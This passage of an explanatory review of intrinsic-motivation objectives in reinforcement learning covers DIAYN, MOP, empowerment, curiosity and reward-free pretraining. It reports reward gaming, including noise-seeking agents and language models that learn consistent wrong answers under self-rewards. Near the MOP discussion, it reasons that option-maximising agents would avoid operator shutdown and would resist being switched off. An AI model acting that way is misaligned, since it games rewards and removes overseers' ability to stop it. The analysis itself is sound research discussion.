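To calculate the first term, a second network, the discriminator, predicts the skill from the state. If it gives the true skill a probability of $q(z|s)$, the agent receives a reward of $\ln q(z|s) + \ln 50$, since there are 50 equally likely skills. The reward is 0 if the state gives no information about the skill, 3.22 nats if it narrows the skill down to two, and 3.91 nats if it identifies the skill. Two skills are easy to distinguish if the agent circles left under one and right under the other. This may be why the skills differed in their turning, especially as four of the seven available movements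 are turns.

Action entropy, the second term, contributed almost nothing to the reward in this study. The main text includes it at full weight, but according to the appendix, the agent received it only as a bonus weighted by 0.001. With seven actions, entropy is at most $\ln 7 = 1.95$ nats, so the bonus added no more than 0.002 nats per decision, compared with up to 3.91 for being identifiable. DIAYN's success is therefore evidence for rewarding distinguishable skills, but not for rewarding action entropy.

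### Predicting the next turn

Kutscher and colleagues trained a simple statistical decoder to predict the direction of each turn from activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, in the inferior posterior slope for flies and in the policy's networks for agents. A second decoder used only the average forward and turning speeds over the same period, to test how much current behaviour already revealed about the turn. The scores average the accuracy for left and right turns, so guessing scores 50%.

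| | Left turns | Right turns | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| NGU (rewards novelty) | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| γ-progress (rewards better predictions) | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| MAX (rewards disagreement between models) | 4 | 18,486 | 50.0% | 92.2% |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 195 | 189 | 53.9% | 52.3% |

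In both the flies and DIAYN, internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as movement did. But DIAYN's turns were much easier to predict than the flies', and it made fewer than half as many per minute. NGU's scores were closer to the flies', but its internal activity predicted turns no better than its movement did. MAX's score from movement means little because it depends on four left turns.

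DIAYN also matched the differences between individual flies. Kutscher and colleagues measured turning bias as the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to left turns. It averaged 0.17 across the nine flies, with a standard deviation of 1.90, and −0.37 across nine DIAYN skills, with a standard deviation of 2.27. Untrained networks had a similar average but a standard deviation of only about 0.3. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may have one fairly fixed way of exploring, and that evolution favours variety between flies because the population then covers more ground.

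Another similarity was in how activity related to movement. In flies, the difference between left and right brain activity correlates with turning speed (0.19), and the sum of the two correlates with forward speed (0.43). A DIAYN network has no left and right halves, so Kutscher and colleagues searched ten summary components of its activity for the pair that best fitted this pattern. The best pair had correlations of 0.15 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 and 0.11 in the untrained network.

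A simpler explanation for some of the decoder's accuracy may be that the flies differed in which way they usually turned. Kutscher and colleagues pooled turns from all nine flies and tested the decoder on new turns from the same flies. One fly turned left 140 times and right only twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Someone who knew only which fly was on the ball, and always guessed its more common direction, would score 61%. If the decoder can tell the flies apart by their brain activity, it could achieve most of its improvement over chance, from 50% to 66.5%, without detecting anything about the coming turn.

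The same applies to DIAYN, which kept one skill for each 30-minute run and received that skill as an input to its network. A decoder that identifies the skill can predict which way the agent tends to turn. A decoder given only the raw sensory input from the agent's body predicted 79.1% of turns, only three points less than one given the network's activity. Most of what looks like a plan is therefore already visible in the agent's posture and movement.

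Each objective was also trained only once, so we don't know how much of the ranking is due to chance. Brezovec and colleagues attribute part of the flies' turning bias to slight asymmetries in how they mounted each fly. An objective that reproduces the full spread is therefore partly reproducing an effect of the mounting.

### Walking without a destination

A fly walking on a ball in the dark stays in place, with no food to reach and no obstacle to go around, so James's test can't be applied. The study compares styles of wandering, and two animals with different goals could wander in the same style.

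A match also doesn't show that the flies share DIAYN's objective. Nine simulated flies, each with a fixed preference for left or right and no objective, could reproduce the spread of turning biases, and anyone who could tell them apart could predict their turns better than chance. The results count more clearly against the objectives that failed, at least as the study implemented them, because they produced behaviour that real flies don't show, such as turning right 500 times a minute. A better test of what a fly pursues would be to change what its actions lead to, for example by making left turns bring food or switch on a light, and see which objective predicted how its behaviour changed.

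The seven ready-made movements also account for much of the resemblance. The timing of the legs comes from a built-in rhythm generator, the steps come from a recording of a real fly, and grooming is a replay of another recording. All 20 agents therefore walked like flies whenever they chose to walk, as did the untrained networks. The objectives determined only how often and in what order the agents chose each movement. The quadruped experiment is better evidence that an intrinsic objective can produce walking itself, because its agents had to discover how to coordinate eight joints. Kutscher and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed set of movements limits what the agents can learn, and propose letting future agents learn the movements as well as how to choose between them.

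## What the designer still chooses

The simulated fly walked, turned, stopped and groomed because its designers gave it those movements. Every agent described so far depends on similar choices, even though its objective specifies no task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues nevertheless hold that MOP eliminates the problem of defining a reward function, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report that their agent needed neither an engineered reward nor any parameter tuning. One way to test these claims is to keep the objective the same, change one design choice at a time, and see whether the agent pursues something else.

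### Death and energy

In the quadruped experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the absorbing states as the only conditions they imposed from outside. A robot lying on its back can still move its eight joints, so its actions could be just as varied as when it was standing. Without the absorbing states, the simulation would have continued after a fall, and a MOP agent with $\beta = 0$ would have had no reason to stay upright. Its best policy would have been to apply random torques wherever it lay.

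The designer also chooses what counts as death for the cart and pole. The agent has five actions in every living state, so it would push at random if no angle or position counted as death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set the angle limit at 36 degrees instead of the usual 12, which gave the agent room to "dance". They acknowledge that absorbing states and internal states such as energy are critical for producing interesting behaviour, and that a MOP agent in open space without constraints is just a random walker.

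The designer can also control behavior through the energy variable. MOP agents with small energy stores eat more often, so a designer can set how often an agent eats by changing its body instead of its reward. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found that other energy settings made all their agents more or less cautious without changing how the three objectives compared.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an energy variable to keep an empowerment agent from getting stuck playing with a switch that has many settings. Such a switch attracts the agent because it is easy to control and has many possible results. A dial with 1,000 settings offers 9.97 bits of empowerment, more than the 7.79 bits from ten steps in an open grid. Belikov thinks that changes to the agent probably can't solve this, and suggests changing its world instead. Every action would use energy,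 and below a critical level the agent's movements would become noisy or some of its actions would stop working, so its empowerment would fall unless it recharged. The expected result is an agent that forages, plays, returns to base and starts again. It would have no reward for this routine, but the designer would have added the energy variable to produce it.

### Eight names for two actions

At the junction described earlier, a MOP agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ chooses among a room with four actions, a room with two, and death. Suppose the two actions in the smaller room are moving to its left side and to its right side. If the designer lists each move four times under different names, the agent has eight actions in that room but can't do anything new.

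At this discount factor, the weight of each exit equals the number of actions behind it:

| Exit | Actions in the original list | Probability | Actions in the new list | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger room | 4 | 4/7 | 4 | 4/13 |
| Smaller room | 2 | 2/7 | 8 | 8/13 |
| Death | 1 | 1/7 | 1 | 1/13 |

The agent now prefers the room where it can do less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this almost completely reverses its earlier preference, which was to choose the larger room 512 times as often as the smaller one.

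Duplicates like these are common in practice. A software agent can often give the same instruction by typing a command, clicking a button or using a menu. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) discuss a state with three actions, two of which lead to the same place. An agent that maximises action entropy goes there two-thirds of the time, although an even split between the two destinations would make its next state more varied. They also tested agents in a four-room grid with several copies of the action "right", a start at the bottom right and a goal at the top left. The extra copies push an entropy-seeking agent away from the goal.

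Someone has to decide how different two movements must be to count as two actions, even if pressing different buttons is a kind of variety when the buttons do the same thing. A defender of MOP could reasonably argue that it is, since an animal that reaches for a fruit in eight ways has moved in eight ways. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues don't address how an agent finds out which actions it has, but they suggest using affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment allows a creature to do.

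### Entropy relative to a default

The designer can correct for the length of the list by using entropy relative to a default policy that chooses evenly among the available actions. Adding names to the list then no longer makes a room more attractive.

The correction also removes the agent's reason to avoid death, and its best policy is a random walk. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put such an agent in the four rooms, it died very quickly.

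Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a different default policy would restore the survival instinct. Suppose the default policy always chooses evenly among nine actions, even for a dead agent that has only one. A living agent can still score 0, but a dead one now scores $-\ln 9$, or −2.20 nats, at every step. This objective differs from MOP's only by a constant, so it leads to the same behaviour. They reject this formulation because they see no justification for a default policy that includes impossible actions. Still, it shows that the penalty for death is the logarithm of the number of actions the designer lists for a living agent, minus the logarithm of the number listed for a dead one.

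By the same calculation, if a designer left all nine commands on the list after a failure, ordinary action entropy would give the agent no reason to avoid failing. Many programs do continue to accept commands after something has gone wrong, but ignore them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a milder version, in which every living state had nine actions and only death had one. The agent's behaviour changed because being next to a wall no longer reduced its number of options.

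Baram and colleagues offer a repair that keeps the survival instinct. They replace action entropy with the entropy of the next state, so actions with identical results count as one. In the relabelled room, the agent again earns $\ln 2$ per step, and the junction probabilities return to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The score for an action splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\ln P(s'|s,\pi)\big] = H(S'|s,a) + D_{KL}\big[P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,\pi)\big]$$

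The entropy term measures how unpredictable an action's result is. The relative-entropy term measures how much the action's results differ from what the agent's policy produces on average. Baram and colleagues focus on the relative-entropy term because they consider unpredictable results undesirable for control. This term, averaged over the agent's actions, is the mutual information between the action and the next state. Their fix therefore turns action entropy into something close to one-step empowerment, which depends on how the designer describes states.

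### What counts as a different state

Renaming actions or adding buttons that do nothing does not change empowerment. It is 1 bit in the smaller room, where the agent can end up on the left or the right, and 2 bits in the larger room if the four actions there lead to four different places.

But suppose each of the eight names refers to a button, and the last button pressed stays lit. If the state records only the agent's position, nothing has changed. If it also records which button is lit, the agent can bring about eight different states, and its empowerment rises to 3 bits. The agent now prefers the smaller room, although the designer has changed only the description of the world. Baram and colleagues' repair would be affected too, because actions that light different buttons no longer have the same result.

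MOP with $\beta = 0$ avoids this problem because it counts only actions. With a positive $\beta$, it also depends on how the state is described. Suppose the smaller room keeps its two actions and gains a screen that is blank when the agent arrives, then shows one of eight random colours at each step. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the room has its usual weight of 2 if the state leaves out the colour. Including the colour raises the weight to 16, and the agent chooses that room 16 times in 21.

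Klyubin and colleagues' answer is to count only differences that the agent can sense, which leaves the designer to choose the sensors. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) call this a "frame-of-reference" problem. If someone else defines the states, an agent that maximises empowerment may become specialised to the quirks of that definition. They propose that agents should instead seek control over their own store of knowledge. In their example, an agent learning melodies keeps a library of small musical programs and prefers a library that it can modify in many predictable ways. But a designer still has to provide the operations for modifying the library, such as combining two programs or changing a parameter.

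Entropy also doesn't depend on how far apart two states are, so the size of the noise didn't affect the quadruped's bonus. Some exploration methods use a measure of distance between states, but that is one more thing to specify. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) notes that methods relying on a hand-specified measure are difficult to extend to raw images, and has the agent learn a measure instead.

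### The horizon and β

As the junction example showed, the discount factor changes the risks a MOP agent will take. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used 0.98 for the prey, 0.99 for the four rooms and 0.999 for the quadruped, which correspond to horizons of about 50, 100 and 1,000 steps.

The length of a step also affects how far ahead the agent looks. The cart moves in steps of 0.02 seconds, so with $\gamma = 0.98$ its agent looks about one second ahead. If a programmer halved the step to make the physics more accurate and left $\gamma$ alone, the agent would look only about half a second ahead.

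Empowerment can be even more sensitive to its horizon. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose observations alternate between a display, which the agent can change by pressing buttons, and an alarm, which it can't affect. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit if the horizon ends on the display's turn and 0 if it ends one step later. These differences average out over a long run, so they don't change which policy is best for an agent that maximises its average empowerment.

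The choice of $\beta$ determines whether a MOP agent is attracted to noise, as in the noisy room, and whether it leaves the fence open for its pet. The theorem behind MOP covers only equal weights, so it doesn't support the usual choice of $\beta = 0$, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say they made for simplicity. Their claim that MOP has no parameter to tune is therefore too strong, though they are right that it avoids two choices their active-inference agent requires, the preference distribution and the precision.

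### Why not seek death?

Kiefer, who treats all three theories as forms of constrained entropy maximisation, argues that MOP's constraint is hidden.

The limit in empowerment is control. The mutual information between actions $A$ and the final observation $O$ is $H(A) - H(A|O)$, so the agent's actions should be as varied as possible while remaining easy to work out from their results. In active inference, the limit is the agent's model of how it normally lives. Its beliefs should be as spread out as possible, provided that its observations remain probable under that model. Kiefer applies this idea to plans as well as beliefs, using a quantity called generalised free energy:

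$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}[G_\pi] - H\big(Q(\pi)\big)$$

Here $Q(\pi)$ is the probability that the agent gives to each plan, and $G_\pi$ is the plan's expected free energy. Minimising $F$ spreads the agent's choices over many plans, as the sampling described earlier does. Kiefer uses this to respond to the criticism that active inference is deterministic. The main remaining difference is that active inference has an explicit constraint, while MOP appears to have none.

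Kiefer then asks why a MOP agent avoids death. In the experiments, a dead agent produces no entropy. But when a physical organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its matter gradually mixes with them. The result has much more entropy than the living body had, so an agent that wanted only entropy should favor death.

Kiefer argues that MOP agents stay separate from their environment because the model has already divided the world into the agent's actions and everything else. Only an agent that remains separate can have actions, so the division builds in the goal of preserving that separation. Kiefer compares this to the control constraint in empowerment and calls it a "sense of self".

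The strength of the argument depends on $\beta$. Suppose the state at the junction includes the agent's remains, which start in a known arrangement and then shift at random among 1,000 arrangements at every step. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, death has a weight of 1,000, compared with 4 and 2 for the two rooms, and the agent chooses it 99.4% of the time. With $\beta = 0$, the remains make no difference, and the agent chooses death one time in seven, as before. Kiefer is therefore right about an agent that seeks the entropy of both states and actions, but most MOP agents seek only the entropy of their own actions.

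Even then, the designer has to decide which events count as the agent's choices. A decaying body moves in many unpredictable ways, and the action list excludes those movements only because the designer doesn't count them as the agent's. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept Kiefer's point. They describe survival as implicit in how MOP treats terminal states, and their algorithm assigns zero value to every state where the agent has no energy.

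### Are these choices goals?

Defenders of intrinsic objectives can point out that reward-based agents need the same modelling choices. A designer has to specify states, actions, a discount factor and absorbing states before writing any reward function. Absorbing states can also strongly affect a reward maximiser, which will try to avoid ending the episode if every step brings a positive reward and try to end it if every step brings a penalty.

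This reply shows that a MOP designer has one fewer thing to specify, but the remaining choices do more to determine what the agent pursues than they would for a reward maximiser. The list of actions, which mainly affects what a reward maximiser can do, also affects what a MOP agent values. If the designer of Murphy's column listed "down" eight times, an agent rewarded for reaching the bottom would still go straight down, but the same duplication can reverse a MOP agent's preference between two rooms.

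Another reply is that bodies and mortality are facts about an agent, not goals that someone gave it. This reply works well for animals, whose bodies arguably provide their own standards of success and failure. Nobody decided that a starved mouse can't run, and if a scientist models the mouse's body incorrectly, observation can correct the mistake.

For a robot, the reply works in some cases. A robot with a flat battery can't move, so treating an empty battery as an absorbing state describes the machine accurately. The designer chose the battery and perhaps the charger's location, but the agent doesn't pursue that location for its own sake, and if someone moves the charger, the agent will go to the new place. The limit on the quadruped's height is different, because a fallen robot can still move its legs. Treating a fall as death may be sensible if falls damage the robot or make it useless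 to its owner, but in the second case the limit reflects what the owner wants.

A designer could use the same method to make a robot avoid almost any outcome. Suppose a household robot's program treats a broken plate as an absorbing state, allowing the robot only one action from then on even though its motors still work. A far-sighted MOP agent would take great care of plates. Its objective wouldn't mention them, but the designer would have given it the goal of keeping them intact as surely as if they had written a penalty for breaking one.

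The reply is weakest for software agents, because few of their failures are permanent by nature. Operators can restart a program that crashes or restore it from a copy. Suppose a MOP agent crashes and can do nothing for ten steps, until operators restart it, and that it would otherwise have the same number of options at every step. It loses 65% of the value of its future at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only 1% at $\gamma = 0.999$. If nobody restarts it, it loses all of that value. Some limits on software are real, such as running out of memory or losing access to a network, but the people who run the program usually set those too. A software agent that maximised its future options would therefore learn to avoid whatever those people had decided should end those options.

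## Whether intrinsic objectives get particular tasks done

An agent that keeps its options open may still fail to do a particular task, such as washing the dishes. Many researchers who use intrinsic objectives accept this, and use the intrinsic objective to prepare the agent and a reward to specify the task. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) compares such an agent to a three-year-old in a playground, and describes curiosity as a way to learn skills that may help the agent pursue rewards later.

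One way to combine the two is to add them. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a common formula:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{int}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and the agent pursues both at once. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026) point out in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* that the best policy for such a mixture is generally not the best one for the task. The alternative is to train the agent on the intrinsic objective alone and then switch to the reward.

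### Curiosity in video games

A more extreme test leaves out the task's reward and checks whether the agent does the task anyway. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), using 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Their agent predicted what would happen next, and its only reward was the size of its prediction error. The researchers used the game's score only to evaluate the agent.

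Predicting every pixel worked badly, so the agent predicted a compressed description of the screen instead. In one version, a random neural network produced the description. In another, a network learned to work out which action the agent had just taken, so its description kept mainly what the agent could affect. The agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games with the learned network and in 70% with the random one. Beating a random player is easy, but some of the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

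Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells an agent when an episode has ended, because it can leak information about the score. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score. Without the signal, dying returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start so often that they could predict it well. A MOP agent instead avoids death because its designer has made death an absorbing state.

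Curiosity leads to a good score in *Breakout* because the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks more out. The researchers suggest that game designers are good at using curiosity to lead players through a game. When novelty and score are only weakly related, a curious agent can do worse than a random one, as happened in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*.

When curious agents controlled both paddles in two-player *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. The agents had clearly learned to return the ball, but a human player returns it to win the point, which ends the rally.

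### The noisy television

To show how prediction error can mislead an agent, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. They also rewarded the agent for reaching the farthest room. With this reward alone, it never found the room. When curiosity was added without the television, it usually learned to get there every time. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the room.

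Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, state the problem as an equation. Let $\theta$ stand for the fixed facts about how the environment works, which the agent doesn't know, and $h_t$ for everything it has seen and done before time $t$. If the agent makes the best possible predictions, its expected surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_t|h_t)\big] = \underbrace{I(s_t;\theta\,|\,h_t)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{H(s_t\,|\,h_t,\theta)}_{\text{noise}}$$

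Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss brings 1 bit of surprise, all of it information about the coin, and later tosses bring none. A coin the agent knows is fair brings 1 bit of surprise at every toss but no information. After ten tosses, an agent that seeks surprise has earned ten times as much from the fair coin. MOP also rewards the noise term when $\beta$ is positive and the agent knows how its world works, so the noisy room attracted MOP agents for the same reason.

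Rewarding information gain alone would solve the problem, but information gain is hard to compute. Elmoznino and colleagues consider a shortcut that uses a sequence model, a network that can pick up patterns from its input without further training. One version rewards the agent for an observation according to how much it improves the model's later predictions. They prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions equals information gain in every Markov decision process. One difficulty is that noise can last more than one step. If the television picks a picture at random and shows it for two steps, seeing the picture once helps the agent predict the next step but teaches the agent nothing about how the world works. The shortcut works better when an action's result doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments.

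### Reward-free pretraining for robots

*URLB* (the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) is a standard test of the two-stage approach. It uses three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. An agent spends up to 2 million steps in one of these bodies without a task, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task such as running, jumping or reaching for a target. A score of 100% means the agent does as well as one trained on the task's reward for 2 million steps.

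Laskin and colleagues tested eight intrinsic objectives, which rewarded agents for prediction error or uncertainty, for visiting varied states, or for learning distinguishable skills. The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. Longer pretraining did not help or made the agent worse in 9 of 18 comparisons. When agents received exact positions instead of images, training from scratch worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. The skill-based methods, including DIAYN, did worst overall. DIAYN best matched the wandering of real flies, so exploring in a lifelike way does not necessarily prepare an agent well for a task.

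A year later, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, largely solved the image version. They gave the agent a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, so that it could practise in imagination. All the scores below are for agents that learned each task in 100,000 frames:

| Method | Pretraining without reward | World model | Score |
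|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28.2% |
| Disagreement | Yes | No | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.6% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 93.6% |

Pretraining adds about 48 points when the agent has a world model, compared with about 21 when it doesn't. Rajeswar and colleagues explain that an agent without a world model stores what it has learned in a policy and value estimates, which both depend on the reward it was pursuing. A world model describes how the body and its surroundings respond to actions, and those responses stay the same when the task changes.

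Their best agent therefore kept its world model and always discarded the value estimates from pretraining. It kept its pretrained policy for the legged robots but not for the arm, because an agent that has learned to move far from its starting point may miss a nearby target. By the end, the agent hardly pursued the intrinsic objective. The objective had mainly determined what experience the agent collected, and this did not always help. For the arm, acting at random prepared the agent better than seeking surprise or varied states.

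Pretraining still saves training steps when the same body is used for several tasks. Training separately on four tasks for 2 million steps each takes 8 million steps, while pretraining once and adapting four times takes 2.4 million. The saving depends on the environment staying much the same, as it did in this benchmark. Burda and colleagues found that what a curious agent learned on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* helped it a lot on the second level, but less on the third, where the colours change from day to night.

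### Spreading out over the world

Some of these methods use entropy, but they measure the entropy of something different from what MOP measures. According to Bolland and colleagues, Hazan and colleagues were the first, in 2019, to motivate agents to maximise the entropy of the states they visit over time. An agent that walks steadily round a ring of eight cells scores the maximum of 3 bits on this measure, but it would score zero under MOP, as would an agent that always alternates two meals.

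An agent can also score well on this measure without exploring much in any one attempt. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start of each attempt to choose between two rooms, then stays in the one it enters. Over many attempts it divides its time equally between the rooms, but it sees only one per attempt. Bolland and colleagues instead reward an agent at each step for the variety of states and actions that lie ahead of it. Their agents often covered more ground within an attempt, though with slightly less variety across attempts, and learned to explore faster. But when the agents also had a task, most of the methods performed about equally well on these benchmarks, despite the differences in exploration.

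### What skill discovery can and cannot supply

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that skill discovery methods based on mutual information don't learn every useful behaviour, because some rewards call for a policy that is not among the skills. A designer therefore can't rely on these methods to avoid choosing a task in advance.

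A machine with three levers shows how this can happen. Each lever releases a ball, with these probabilities:

| Lever | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 35% | 35% | 30% |

If the agent has two equally common skills, pulling A and pulling B, the colour of the ball carries 0.45 bits of information about the skill. If it adds pulling C as a third, equally common skill, the information falls to 0.34 bits, because C's results are easy to confuse with those of A and B. The best set of skills by this measure therefore leaves C out. A designer who then wants green balls needs the agent to pull C, which it has never learned to prefer.

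Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a positive result. Under a certain kind of adaptation, the skills taken together give the agent the best starting point for the worst-case reward. In the example, an agent that pulls A and B equally often gets 45% red, 45% blue and 10% green. Measured by relative entropy, the results of A and B are each 0.45 bits from this mixture, and those of C are 0.22 bits from it. Any other starting mixture would be more than 0.45 bits from the results of at least one lever. The agent is therefore never very far from the behaviour it needs, but it can't tell which behaviour that is until it has a reward.

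### Language models that reward their own confidence

A language model has learned a lot before reinforcement learning begins, so an internal signal may be enough to improve it. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems using its own confidence as the only reward. It did as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model rewarded for correct answers, and it improved more at writing code.

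Their measure of confidence rises as the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) move further from uniform. This method therefore rewards a model for favouring some tokens over others, whereas MOP penalises an agent for favouring some actions over others. The methods differ because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and the text with the most entropy would be a random string of them. Reducing entropy makes the model's most likely answer even more likely.

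Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100%. If it had started with the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, the same training would reduce its accuracy to zero. This training helps overall if the model's most common answer is right on enough questions.

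A model that is always wrong can have entropy as low as one that is always right, so entropy alone can't be used to tell them apart. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first its performance rivalled that of models trained on correct answers. With longer training it collapsed as the model learned to give consistent wrong answers, since even giving the same answer to every question would earn the full reward.

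### A capable agent with no task

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) examines what a capable language model does with no task and no computed objective. The study gave 13 agents simulated bodies on an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, acted through text commands and had 30 hours. The instructions named no activity or goal. The island reset every hour, but the agent could keep notes in text files.

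The agents built towers, drew pictures with the cubes, and invented versions of bowling and basketball. One spelled its name. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the highest point on the island. Three stacked cubes against it, and five used the rock as a step. Some agents spent time doing nothing, replying with only a full stop when automatically prompted to continue.

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour on each of four tasks and compared it with a newcomer that ran on the same model but had no notes. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, but only two of the newcomers did. Building more than two required extra cubes, which an agent can make by throwing the rock hard. When the researchers deleted one agent's notes about this trick,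 its average fell from six towers to two.

The notes could also harm performance. Experienced agents and newcomers did about equally well at building a single tall tower, but two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer. One agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed that belief. Another noted that jumping was useless for climbing and never got onto a raised platform.

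A file in the main experiment told the agents that they were curious and easily bored. Five more agents, which had a shorter prompt and no such file, took up about the same range of activities. Agents that ran on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the file but took up a much narrower range. The variety therefore seems to depend more on the model than on being told to be curious. Bowling and basketball probably came from the human writing the models had learned from. The experiment supports the idea that undirected activity can prepare an agent for later tasks, but it doesn't test entropy or empowerment, because nobody gave the agents either objective.

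### High scores for nothing useful

An agent with a fixed intrinsic objective may find an easier way to satisfy it than learning anything useful. Belikov describes many such cases besides the switch with too many settings:

| What the agent seeks | An easy way to get it |
|---|---|
| Prediction errors | Watch a source of noise |
| Information about the current state | Keep throwing a die, for 1.79 nats per throw |
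| Control over what it will later observe | Write random symbols in a notebook |
| Control over another agent's replies | Send random messages to a partner that answers predictably |
| Distinguishable skills | Move a short way in a different direction for each skill |

The die traps an agent only if the agent values information about the current state rather than about how the world works.

Belikov suggests that an agent could ignore noise by using a network that predicts its actions, since the network's description of the world would leave out what the agent can't control. But Burda and colleagues used this kind of description in their maze, and the television still slowed the agent down. The agent's own action changed the channel, so a new picture probably helped the network identify that action.

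Another remedy is to combine objectives that fail in different ways. Belikov imagines an agent that can change the pixels of an image. If it maximised empowerment alone, it might produce images that look like noise. Belikov would add a reward for images in which one part helps to predict another, a reward for variety between images, and a penalty for pointless changes. Each of the four terms has its own weight, so the designer faces much the same problem as the engineer of the dishwashing robot. Belikov acknowledges that such an agent could still produce barcodes and repeated textures that people find dull, and proposes testing whether scarce energy and competition would steer agents away from such images.

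### When exploring a world means succeeding in it

Suppose a curious agent scores 50 points more than a random player in some game. Neither learns from the score, so if the designer reversed its sign, both would play as before and the curious agent would score 50 points less than the random player. Likewise, any agent that learns without reward and beats the random player at one task must lose by the same margin at the same task with the score reversed. An intrinsic objective therefore can't make an agent good at tasks in general, and any success depends on a match between the objective and the task.

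In *Breakout*, curiosity leads to a high score largely because of how the game is designed. A reward for staying alive also produces a high score, so the result is weak evidence for curiosity in particular. Other intrinsic objectives can help with a wider range of tasks. Most tasks that people set a robot require it to remain upright and working, so an objective that keeps it that way will help with many of them. The same objective will get in the way if the task is to lie still or to let someone switch the robot off.

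This argument mostly doesn't apply to preparation. An accurate world model can help with a task and its opposite, because both depend on the same predictions. For example, a robot that had played in a kitchen for a week might know how plates slip and how water runs, and it could use that knowledge equally well to clean the plates or to smash them. The benefit can be attributed to the intrinsic objective if the agent learns later tasks faster than one that spent the same amount of time acting at random. The objectives that favor surprise or varied states passed that test for the legged robots but failed it for the arm.

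## What follows for theories of agency

Some philosophers explain wanting in terms of reward. If an agent goes round an obstacle to reach food without any reward for eating, these philosophers can say either that entropy is its reward or that it acts purposefully without wanting anything. The choice depends partly on what we mean by agency. The weakest claim is that the agent's behaviour is goal-directed. A stronger claim is that the goal is the agent's own, and not just its designer's goal or an observer's description. A different claim is that something matters to the agent. Few people think that winning or losing matters to a chess program, even though its behaviour is directed at winning.

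### When prediction settles the matter

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). The paper compares a device description, which lists how a system responds to each input, with an agent description, which assigns the system a goal and works out its actions from that goal. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

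In a simplified version, suppose a hungry agent in the four-room arena makes ten moves from ten different cells, each straight towards the food. A device description is a table that assigns one of nine actions to each cell. If all tables are equally likely beforehand, those ten moves have a probability of $9^{-10}$, or about one in 3.5 billion. An agent description might be that the agent is heading for one of the arena's 100 or so cells and makes the right move 90% of the time, which gives the same moves a probability of $0.01 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about one in 290. If the two descriptions started out equally likely, the odds are now about 12 million to one in favour of the agent description.

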